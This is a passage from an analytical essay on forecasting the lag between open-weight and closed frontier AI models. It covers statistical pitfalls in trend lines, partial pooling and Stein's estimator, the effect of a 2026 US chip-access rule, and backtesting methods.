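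On 3 December, Raschka measured a lag of 93 days. This isn't a strict test of the line, because the line is based on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores. Raschka used the firm's Progress Index instead, because the tests in the Intelligence Index change from version to version. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes the Progress Index as an item response theory estimate. In August, the firm listed nine tests for the Intelligence Index. The version in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* also has nine, but five are new and the other four are new versions of old tests. The firm had therefore replaced the forecast's scale before the forecast date. Still, a three-month lag on a closely related index makes parity on the old Intelligence Index unlikely.

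A straight line was also the wrong shape for the lag. Under the usual rule, the lag can't fall below zero, because an open-weight model that beats every closed model has no earlier closed match to count from, so a falling straight line must eventually fail. On the tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the lag was 9.8 months for DeepSeek V3 in December 2024 and 3.4 months for GLM-5.2 in June 2026. A straight line through those two points gives 1.4 months for 3 December 2026 and reaches zero in late March 2027. A curve that falls by a constant percentage gives 2.4 months for that date and never reaches zero. The curve is closer to Raschka's 93 days (about 3.1 months), but both projections exaggerate the decline because they start from the tracker's widest gap.

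### When one capability moves the average

Dborin's single trend line hid the fact that the coding lag fell from 15 months to one or two while most other lags rose. If only the coding lag fell and the average over all 18 capabilities stayed level, the other 17 lags must have risen by about 0.8 months on average.

An invented example with five benchmarks shows how an average can move against most of its parts. The figures are lags in months.

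| | Start | After two years | After four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Each of the other four | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Average of all five | 5.4 | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| Line through the first two averages | 5.4 | 3.6 | 1.8 |

In the first two years, the average lag falls by a third because coding's lag drops to zero, even though the other four lags rise. The trend line continues downward, but the actual average starts to rise because coding's lag can't fall further and the other four keep rising. After four years, the trend line's forecast is less than half the actual average.

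There was little reason to expect other capabilities to follow coding. Interconnects had cited public code and "clever verifiable rewards" as reasons for open models to stay close in coding. A program can run a model's code and check whether it works, which gives developers an easily obtained training signal. Many other skills have neither a large public archive nor an automatic check. Kimi K3's cyber results in July were weak even though its general lag was only about three months, which is another reason not to treat one capability's lag as typical.

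The lag on an index can fall even when the average of the lags in separate categories doesn't. Measuring the index lag means combining the scores first, then finding the earliest closed model with the same combined score. Suppose a closed model scores 50 in each of four equally weighted categories. An open-weight model that scores 62 in coding and 46 in the other three also averages 50, so it has caught up on the index but is behind in three of the four categories.

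Real profiles can be more uneven than that. Raschka cites Mistral Large 4, which scores 26.0 overall on the Intelligence Index, but 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general ability, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science.

Coding skill also affects parts of the index outside the coding category. In Artificial Analysis's current methodology, that category has a weight of 25%. Another 15% comes from science tasks that a model carries out in a computer terminal, and 15% from office projects in which its main tool runs code. A model that improves only at writing and running code could therefore gain on tests that make up 55% of the index. These weights postdate Dborin's forecast, so the effect may have been larger or smaller in June.

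The regression with a term for each benchmark doesn't solve this problem, because every benchmark in it shares the same trend, β. Giving each benchmark its own β would have separated coding from the rest, but it would also have meant estimating each trend from far fewer lags.

### How many cases are in 110 datapoints?

The threshold analysis of 17 benchmarks counts a pair of models only once per benchmark, but one release can pass thresholds on many benchmarks at once. The lags that end with DeepSeek's R1, for example, are largely repeated measurements of one event, because every one of them would have been a month longer if DeepSeek had released R1 a month later.

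Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from each household. Their correction is

n<sub>eff</sub> = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where:

- n is the number of datapoints;
- m is the average number of datapoints per release;
- ρ is the correlation between datapoints from the same release, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical);
- n<sub>eff</sub> is the number of independent datapoints that would give an equally precise average.

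The denominator is the design effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the 110 datapoints come from 15 releases and that ρ is 0.8. Then m is 7.3, the design effect is 6.1, and the 110 datapoints carry about as much information as 18 independent ones.

| Correlation within a release | Equivalent independent datapoints |
|---|---|
| 0 | 110 |
| 0.2 | 49 |
| 0.5 | 26 |
| 0.8 | 18 |
| 1 | 15 |

Even a weak correlation removes more than half of the apparent evidence. Assuming the same scatter as in the earlier regression, the standard error of the typical lag rises from about 6% with 110 cases to about 15% with 18.

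These figures also depend on each release supplying about the same number of datapoints. Suppose one release supplies 40 of the 110 and the other 14 supply five each. The correct m is then the sum of the squared group sizes divided by the total number of datapoints, or 17.7, and the 110 datapoints carry only as much information as about 8 independent ones. A release as influential as R1 could have this effect.

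A trend over time is affected even more than an average, because every datapoint from one release has the same date. A forecaster with 15 releases has at most 15 dates to estimate β from, and adding more thresholds doesn't change that. Measuring the lag every month, as Dborin did, doesn't help much either, because the lag grows by one month every month until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

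Dependence among datapoints from the same release makes the forecaster too confident, though it doesn't push the estimate in a particular direction. A chance run of two or three quick releases can then look like a well-supported trend. A bootstrap that resamples individual datapoints also overstates confidence. Resampling whole releases, with all their datapoints, gives a more realistic range.

### Gaps that close on one measure and widen on another

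Two measures of the same models can also give opposite answers. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, compare a leading developer that spends exponentially more on compute each year with a developer on a fixed budget. Better chips and algorithms help both, so both improve, but the leader improves faster. If P(C) is a model's performance after training with C units of effective compute, the gap after t years is

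P(b<sup>t</sup>C<sub>0</sub>) − P(a<sup>t</sup>C<sub>0</sub>),

where C<sub>0</sub> is the compute both start with, b is the leader's yearly growth factor and a is the other developer's, with b > a > 1.

Fogelson and colleagues prove that this gap shrinks to zero on any measure that has an upper limit and never falls as compute rises, because the leader gets close to the limit first and the other developer then does too. On a measure without a limit, and under a mild condition on how it grows, the gap disappears only if performance grows more slowly than log log C. Hardly anything grows that slowly, since squaring the compute from 10<sup>12</sup> to 10<sup>24</sup> operations raises log log C only from 3.3 to 4.0.

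They illustrate this with the time horizon that the evaluation group METR uses, which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. It has no upper limit, while the success rate on tasks of a fixed length can't exceed 100%. In their example the fixed-budget developer moves along the leader's path at about 55% of the speed, starting level with it at GPT-4. Their published constants imply these gaps:

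| Years after GPT-4 | Gap in time horizon | Gap in success on one-hour tasks | Failures on one-hour tasks, relative to the leader | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42 minutes | 22 points | 1.4 times as many | 11 months |
| 4 | 10 hours | 33 points | 4 times as many | 22 months |
| 8 | 1,300 hours | 7 points | 37 times as many | 43 months |

After eight years, the difference between the two models would be small for someone who needs help with one-hour tasks and can check the results, but very large for someone who needs a model to work alone for months or can't tolerate failures. The success gap also widens before it narrows, so a forecaster who fitted a line to the first four years would wrongly predict that it would keep widening.

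Fogelson and colleagues call these estimates stylised and don't offer them as forecasts. They assume that time horizons double every seven months, but METR reported in November 2026 that the doubling time was now about 3.6 months. Open-weight developers' budgets aren't fixed either, as the size of Kimi K3 shows. Even so, the choice of measure can decide whether a gap appears to close.

The lag in the last column is the same whether one measures time horizons or success rates, because calculating it requires knowing only which model is better and when each came out. This is an advantage over a gap in points, which changes with the scale. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores can roughly rank models but can't establish how much better one is than another. Even on Epoch AI's index, the distance between two scores depends on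 the S-shaped curve the researchers chose. The essay notes that if time horizons were a true scale of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

A lag measured in months still depends on how often companies release models. Suppose the closed frontier rises from 100 to 120 points between January and July, and an open-weight model scores 110 on 1 September. If closed developers release small improvements every month, the frontier reaches 110 around 1 April and the lag is five months. If they release one large improvement on 1 July, the lag is two months, although research may have progressed at the same speed.

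It also depends on whose tests go into the ranking. Trackers of the open-weight lag don't even agree on its direction:

| Measure | Earlier lag | Later lag | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, record-setting releases (*How far behind is open-source AI?*) | 9.8 months, December 2024 | 3.4 months, June 2026 | Shrinking |
| Progress Index, lag at release (Raschka) | 130 days, January 2025 | 64 days, November 2026 | Shrinking |
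| Epoch Capabilities Index, average lag (Epoch AI, October 2025; Epoch AI, May 2026) | About 3 months, 2023 to October 2025 | 4 months, early 2026 | Roughly flat |
| Average over 18 benchmarks (Dborin) | Just under 5 months | Just under 5 months | Flat |
| Thresholds on 17 benchmarks | Low point, January 2025 | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones | Growing |

Some of the disagreement comes from the starting dates. The widest gap on the Intelligence Index tracker came less than a month before the low point in the threshold analysis. But the dates can't explain all of it, since Raschka's series and the threshold analysis both start with R1 and then move in opposite directions. These two also use different tests, and only the threshold analysis averages over all the gaps a model closes.

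The right measure therefore depends on what the forecast is for. Fogelson and colleagues point out that some harms become possible once a model passes a fixed threshold, such as reliably reproducing a software vulnerability. For these harms, defenders need to know when a downloadable model will pass the threshold, and the leader's further progress hardly matters. Other harms depend on quantities without a clear limit, such as how many targets an attacker can reach or how quickly. For these, a persistent lead for closed models could matter a great deal, especially if defenders are the ones using them.

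### The chip rule of November 2026

Every lag in these trends ended before a new American rule on computing power took effect on 19 November 2026. Earlier rules restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent such chips in data centres elsewhere. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which wrote both the earlier rules and the new one, said the new rule was meant to prevent companies from getting around the existing restrictions through remote computing in third countries (BIS, 2026).

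Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China or certain other countries. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. This is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that already provided this much have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The public can comment until 19 January, so BIS may still change the rule.

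Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, so the rule could affect the whole trend. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing people familiar with the matter, that Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expects that to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

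A longer interval between releases lengthens the average lag even if each new model is as close to the frontier as the last. Suppose Moonshot's models are always 64 days behind at release, as Kimi K3.1 Pro was, and no other developer publishes a better one in between. The lag grows until the next release, so it averages about 155 days if releases are six months apart and about 246 days if they are twelve months apart. In practice, a company short of chips would probably also be further behind on release day.

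Other developers might succeed during the wait, but the rule affects several of them at once. The earlier 88% chance that at least one of six developers would succeed assumed that their chances were independent. A chip shortage lowers all the Chinese developers' chances together, so having many of them helps less than that figure implies.

Besides the chip rule, OpenAI and Anthropic have made it harder for rivals to train on their models' answers, a technique called distillation. The Business Times reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model, partly because of these safeguards. The chip rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later. If the lag grows, it will be hard to tell how much each measure contributed.

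A regression can represent such a break with one more term,

ln L<sub>i</sub> = μ + βt<sub>i</sub> + γ<sub>b</sub> + δB<sub>i</sub> + ε<sub>i</sub>,

where B<sub>i</sub> is 1 for releases that the rule affected and 0 for earlier ones. The rule multiplies the lag by exp(δ), so a δ of 0.69 doubles it. But no amount of older data can provide an estimate of δ. If the rule doubles the lag, and lags scatter as much as in the earlier examples, it takes about three independent releases for the change to reach two standard errors. The Intelligence Index tracker has had a new record roughly every two months, so that means waiting about half a year, or longer if releases slow down. The first gaps to close after the rule will also tend to be the short ones, which could make it look harmless for months.

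Until then, the size of the break is a matter of judgement, and assuming a large one would be a mistake. American controls on advanced chips have expanded since October 2022, and Chinese developers became much more competitive during those years. DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning stage on 512 chips, which would fall under the new threshold if they were H100s. Developers can also make smaller models perform better. On 23 November, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets the model perform like those with two to three trillion.

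Again, how long the effect lasts depends on the measure. On capabilities with an upper limit, Fogelson and colleagues expect compute restrictions to delay a rival but not hold it back permanently, as long as the rival's chips and algorithms keep improving. On measures without a limit, the same restrictions can leave a lasting gap.

### Checks before extending a trend

Most of these failures leave signs that a forecaster can look for before publishing a forecast.

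| Possible failure | Check | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The line has an impossible shape | Extend it well past the forecast date | The lag falls below zero |
| One capability drives the average | Leave out each benchmark in turn, and compare the average with the median | The direction changes |
| Many datapoints come from few releases | Resample whole releases, and leave out each release in turn | The range becomes much wider |
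| The measure decides the answer | Repeat the analysis with success rates, failure rates and months | The gap closes on one and widens on another |
| Conditions have changed | List changes in chip supply, law and publishing since the last datapoint, and forecast the newest releases from older data | Several forecasts miss in the same direction |

Dborin's second analysis was a check of this kind, and it showed the line's weakness six months before the date the line predicted. The check for changed conditions is the least reliable, because the list can show that something has changed but not how much the change matters. Starting a new series after a break, as SemiAnalysis does with its three eras, avoids fitting one line across different conditions but leaves very few cases in each series.

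Analogies have several of the same problems. The precedents for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 end with the same release, and the lag for o1-preview roughly doubles when measured with a different set of tests. A precedent from coding may be a poor guide to biology or hacking, and every precedent discussed so far predates the chip rule.

A forecaster who uses analogies can lengthen a forecast on the day such a rule takes effect, without waiting to observe new lags. But the adjustment needs a precedent, and the closest one here is the chip shortage that halted EleutherAI's work on GPT-NeoX. EleutherAI was a volunteer group, so its experience is a weak guide to a company like Moonshot. The checks are also harder to apply to analogies, because two or three cases are too few for resampling or for a useful comparison of the median with the average.

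## How can the two methods be combined?

To predict how soon a new hacking skill will spread, a forecaster can average the recorded lags for cyber skills or for all capabilities. The cyber average is more relevant but rests on very few cases, while the overall average uses many more cases, most of them about other skills. Partial pooling takes a weighted average of the two, and the weight depends on how much individual lags vary and how much capabilities really differ in their typical lag.

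### Partial pooling in four steps

Suppose the forecaster sorts past lags into groups by capability, such as cyber, coding and mathematics. The calculation needs two standard deviations:

- *s* is the spread within groups, or how far single lags typically fall from their own group's long-run average.
- *t* is the spread between groups, or how far the groups' long-run averages typically fall from the overall average.

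The weight then follows in four steps:

1. The average of *n* independent lags from one group has an error variance of s²/n, which shrinks as the group grows.
2. The overall average, used as an estimate for that group, has an error variance of t², because it ignores whatever is special about the group. (This assumes enough groups to pin down the overall average itself.)
3. If the group's own average gets weight *w* and the overall average gets 1 − *w*, the combined estimate has an error variance of w²s²/n + (1 − w)²t².
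4. That variance is smallest when w = n / (n + s²/t²).

For example, suppose three cyber lags average 6 months and the overall average is 4 months. These are close to the figures Barry and Epoch AI give for 2026. The spreads are invented, with *s* at 2 months and *t* at 1.5 months. The weight on the cyber average is 3 / (3 + 4/2.25), or 0.63, so the estimate is 0.63 × 6 + 0.37 × 4, or 5.3 months.

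The overall average carries as much weight as s²/t² cyber lags. Here that ratio is 1.8, so including the overall average is like observing almost two more cyber lags of 4 months each. The combined estimate has a typical error of 0.9 months, compared with 1.2 for the cyber average alone and 1.5 for the overall average alone. The 80% range for the next cyber lag is wide, from about 2.4 to 8.1 months, because single lags vary a lot.

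Real figures give a similar result. AISI measured two lags for GLM-5.2, of four and almost seven months, and one of five months for DeepSeek V4 Pro on short cyber tasks. These lags average 5.3 months, with a standard deviation of about 1.5. If *t* is also 1.5, the cyber average gets a weight of 3/4 and the estimate is 5.0 months. Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched Claude Mythos 5 on AISI's newer ranges with a lag of just under five months, counted to the release of Kimi's weights. The estimate was close, but this is weak evidence for partial pooling because the cyber average and the overall average would each have been less than a month off. Two of the three lags used for the estimate also come from the same model.

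### When one source should dominate

Setting *w* to 1 relies only on close analogues, and setting it to 0 relies only on a pooled average. *Income, education, and other poverty-related variables* (2023) derives the same two limits for hierarchical models, the statistical family that includes partial pooling. The estimate approaches complete pooling as *t* falls to zero and separate group averages as *t* grows without bound.

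In the table, the two averages and *s* are the same as in the example, and the other two numbers vary. Each entry is the estimated cyber lag in months.

| Number of cyber lags | t = 0.5 | t = 1.5 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 4.7 | 5.6 |
| 3 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| 30 | 5.3 | 5.9 | 6.0 |

The cyber average gets more than half the weight once *n* exceeds s²/t². That takes 17 lags if capabilities hardly differ (*t* = 0.5), but only one if they differ a lot (*t* = 4). The recorded differences look substantial. *How far behind are open models* reports a lag about four months longer on private benchmarks than on public ones, and Dborin found that the coding lag fell by more than a year while most others rose. So a few lags from the capability being forecast probably deserve considerable weight, even against a much larger pool.

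The forecast for a capability with no past lags is the overall average, but with a wider range. In the example, the range is 0.8 to 7.2 months, because it has to cover differences between capabilities as well as scatter within them. The same idea improves the regression with a term for each benchmark. The forecaster treats the γs as draws from one distribution with spread *t* instead of estimating each separately, so a new benchmark gets a γ of zero with a margin of error that reflects *t*. The trend β can vary by benchmark in the same way, which would allow for rapid catch-up in coding without assuming the same for other benchmarks.

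Researchers already apply such models to AI test results. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits one to 29,923 results from 54 AI models on 9 benchmarks, using partial pooling to produce estimates for combinations with little data. However, it estimates success on tasks, not lags.

Partial pooling also makes it harder to mistake luck for a real difference. Among 18 benchmarks, the one with the longest average lag may have had a few cases that were slow by chance. *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) shows that partial pooling pulls group estimates together more than it reduces their uncertainty, so fewer differences look statistically significant.

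### Stein's estimator and eighteen batters

The idea goes back to a result that surprised statisticians. Charles Stein showed in 1955 that there is a way to estimate three or more averages at once that has a lower expected total squared error than using each group's own average, whatever the true averages are (Morris and Lysy, 2012, *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models*). Bradley Efron and Carl Morris presented the result to a general audience in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics* (Scientific American, 1977).

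In *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, Efron and Morris (1975) tested the method on 18 baseball players. They took each player's batting average, the share of official attempts that produce a hit, after 45 attempts in the 1970 season and predicted his average for the rest of the season. The early averages varied only slightly more than luck alone would explain, so Stein's estimator gave each player's own record a weight of 0.21 and the group average a weight of 0.79. Compared with using each player's early average alone, this reduced the total squared error, on a transformed scale, from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

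One of the other three was Roberto Clemente. He had started at .400, and Stein's estimator lowered this to .290, but he batted .346 for the rest of the season. Efron and Morris had included him on purpose because his earlier seasons showed he was exceptional. They also tested a rule that limits how far an estimate can move from a player's own record. One version gave .334 for Clemente and reduced the total error further, to about 4.5. A stricter version gave .351, but its total error was about 5.8.

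Stein's guarantee covers the total error across groups, not the error for any one group, so a defender who cares only about hacking can't assume that partial pooling improves the hacking forecast. This is particularly true if there is reason to think that hacking is different from the other groups, such as Moonshot's removal of security data from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training. A limit like Efron and Morris's would help, for example by keeping the estimate within a month of the cyber average.

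A forecaster can also move the estimates toward guesses other than the group average. Stein's result holds for any fixed set of guesses, and the improvement is larger when the guesses are close to the truth. The forecaster could start from a guess based on analogues for each capability, then correct it using the observed lags.

### New products before their first sale

In *New Models from Old*, Lenk and Rao (1990) applied the same reasoning to the Bass model of product sales. They used sales histories from dissimilar products to estimate the distribution of the model's parameters across products. Before a new product launches, the forecast comes entirely from that distribution. As sales figures arrive, the forecast moves toward the product's own pattern.

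Lenk and Rao found that the main benefits of their approach were that it gave forecasts early and adapted them to each product. Other approaches either relied on a linear version of the model, which has well-known faults, or gave reasonable forecasts only after the sales curve had passed its inflection point, when growth stops accelerating and a forecast is much less useful. For AI, the equivalent of a product launch is the day a closed model demonstrates a new kind of skill. The forecast would start from the lags of other skills and change as open-weight models reached the new skill's easier levels.

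### Too few groups to estimate the spread

Partial pooling is unreliable when there are too few groups to estimate *t* well. The usual method estimates *t*² by subtracting the variance expected from noise, s²/n, from the variance of the group averages. Suppose there are three groups of three lags each, and the true values of *s* and *t* are 2 and 1.5. In about 31% of such datasets, the result is zero or negative, so *t* is estimated as zero and partial pooling becomes full pooling, even though the groups differ. With 18 groups of the same size, this happens about 1% of the time if the groups are independent. Benchmarks that test the same models are not independent.

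Three groups are too few to estimate *t* precisely. Epoch AI's lags for general capability, cyber and furniture assembly are 4, about 6.5 and about 7 months. If each were an average of three lags with an *s* of 2, the estimate of *t* would be 1.1 months, with an 80% interval from 0 to 4.8, and the weight on a group's own average could be anything from 0 to 0.95. One group can also dominate the estimate. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used three families of Llama models to estimate how fast the compute needed for a given capability falls. Two families implied that it falls by a factor of four or five a year, and the third implied a factor of twenty.

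*The Quantification of Replicability* (2026), which concerns genomics, recommends a prior distribution for *t*, meaning a range of plausible values chosen before fitting the model. This keeps the estimate of *t* from collapsing to zero, and earlier analyses in the same field can supply the range. AI forecasters have few earlier analyses to draw on, but they can at least publish the forecast for several values of *t*. In the example with three cyber lags, values from 0.5 to 4 give forecasts from 4.3 to 5.8 months, a range that may be narrow enough for many decisions.

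### Weighting every case by similarity

Partial pooling treats all the lags within a group alike. A forecaster can instead give each case its own weight according to how closely it resembles the target, as in the film-revenue study by Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer. One common choice is

w<sub>i</sub> = exp(−d<sub>i</sub>/h),

where d<sub>i</sub> is how different case *i* is from the target and *h* sets how quickly the weight falls with difference. A small *h* leaves only the closest analogue, and a very large one gives the plain average of all cases.

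Suppose the target is a closed model that gained a new skill through further training of an existing model. The forecaster rates each comparable case by its difference from the target, giving 1 to Claude Opus 4.5 (a lag of 4.8 months), 2 to o1-preview (4.3 months), 4 to GPT-4 (16 months) and 6 to GPT-3 (23 months). The table averages these lags on a logarithmic scale.

| h | Forecast lag | Effective number of cases |
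|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.8 months | 1.3 |
| 2 | 5.7 months | 2.6 |
| Very large | 9.3 months | 4 |

The last column is (Σw<sub>i</sub>)² / Σw<sub>i</sub>², the number of equally weighted cases that would give an equally precise average. A forecaster should use this number when calculating the range, because a forecast that includes four cases may depend almost entirely on one.

The method's accuracy depends on the ratings, and similarity scores were little help in the electronics test. Four cases are also too few to tune *h*. Compute is an obvious feature to compare, and it mattered most in the GPT-3 case studies, but it is often missing, so the forecaster would have to guess it. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, examined 62 AI systems and found no public estimate of training compute for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026.

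### Using case knowledge to choose the data

A simpler combination is to use knowledge of individual cases to choose which releases enter the regression, and leave the rest to the regression. The tracker *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this by leaving out Solar Mini, and Cloutier and colleagues do it on a larger scale by dividing releases into eras. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* drops distilled models when it relates capability to training compute, because a distilled model's own training run understates the compute behind it. This is a good reason to exclude them, since it is based on how developers made the models and would apply whatever their scores were.

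A forecaster can keep excluding cases until the answer looks right. Including or excluding each of six disputed releases gives 64 possible datasets, and each exclusion can sound reasonable on its own. As with outliers, the forecaster should therefore choose the rule for excluding cases before fitting any model.

### A fair test on past dates

Whether any of these combinations beats the simpler methods is a question for a backtest, which makes forecasts from old data and compares them with what happened next. A fair one would work like this:

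1. Choose an index, a matching rule and a series of past dates, such as the end of each quarter.
2. At each date, keep only the scores that were public then, including the gaps that were still open.
3. Use each method to forecast the date and lag of the next record-setting open-weight release, with an 80% range for each.
4. Record the outcome, move to the next date and repeat.
5. Score the central forecasts and the ranges separately.

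Raschka's release-day lags allow a small-scale comparison of two simple forecasts, the latest lag and the average of all earlier lags. The comparison starts with Llama 3.1 405B's lag of 71 days.

| Release to forecast | Latest lag | Average of earlier lags | Actual lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71 days | 71 days | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 130 days | 101 days | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 95 days | 99 days | 64 days |

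The average has a lower mean error, 33 days against 42, but only because of Kimi K3. Three forecasts are too few to rank the methods, and this list omits the records that other open-weight models set between R1 and Kimi K3.

Forecast ranges should be scored on both accuracy and narrowness. For an 80% range, the interval score is the width plus ten times the distance by which the outcome falls outside the range, and lower is better. If the lag turns out to be 130 days, a range of 60 to 120 days scores 60 + 10 × 10 = 160, and a range of 30 to 150 days scores 120. If the lag is 95 days, the narrower range scores 60 and the wider one scores 120. It takes much longer to identify a bad forecaster by counting hits alone. Someone whose 80% ranges contain only 60% of outcomes has a 63% chance of getting at least six out of ten right.

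The frozen data have to include the old versions of the tests. For seven systems tested on both versions of METR's time-horizon test, Costa found that differences on a logarithmic scale were about 20% larger on the new version. Stretching the scale like this changes a trend line through the scores but not a lag.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Forecasters can rerun a regression using only the data available in September 2024, but if they know about DeepSeek-R1, they can't forget it when choosing analogues for o1-preview. Language models used as forecasters have the same problem. *FinForesight* (2026), a test of language models on financial forecasts, found signs that all three models had memorised past outcomes. Even on events after its training data ended, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.23 higher in backtests than in live forecasts on one kind of task. The difference fell to 0.008 when the researchers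 limited the model's searches to material from before each forecast date and filtered out leaks.

No one seems to have published a backtest of open-weight lags. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) comes closest, with a backtest of six methods for predicting benchmark scores. It sorts 38 models into four groups by release date, fits the methods to the earliest group and tests them on the next, then adds that group to the data and repeats. Predicting each benchmark score directly from the release date gave a typical error of 12.5 percentage points for frontier models. Predicting a general capability score first, and the benchmark score from that, reduced the error to 8.2 points.

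That result supports borrowing information across benchmarks, but the choice of inputs also mattered. The error rose from 11.9 points to 19.7 when Pimpale and colleagues started from training compute and used ratings from human votes as the intermediate score. They scored only central forecasts, had few frontier models to test on and included no forecasts from analogues.

Forecasters could avoid hindsight altogether by publishing forecasts from each method now and waiting for the results. At the recent pace of about one record every two months, collecting ten outcomes would take more than a year and a half.
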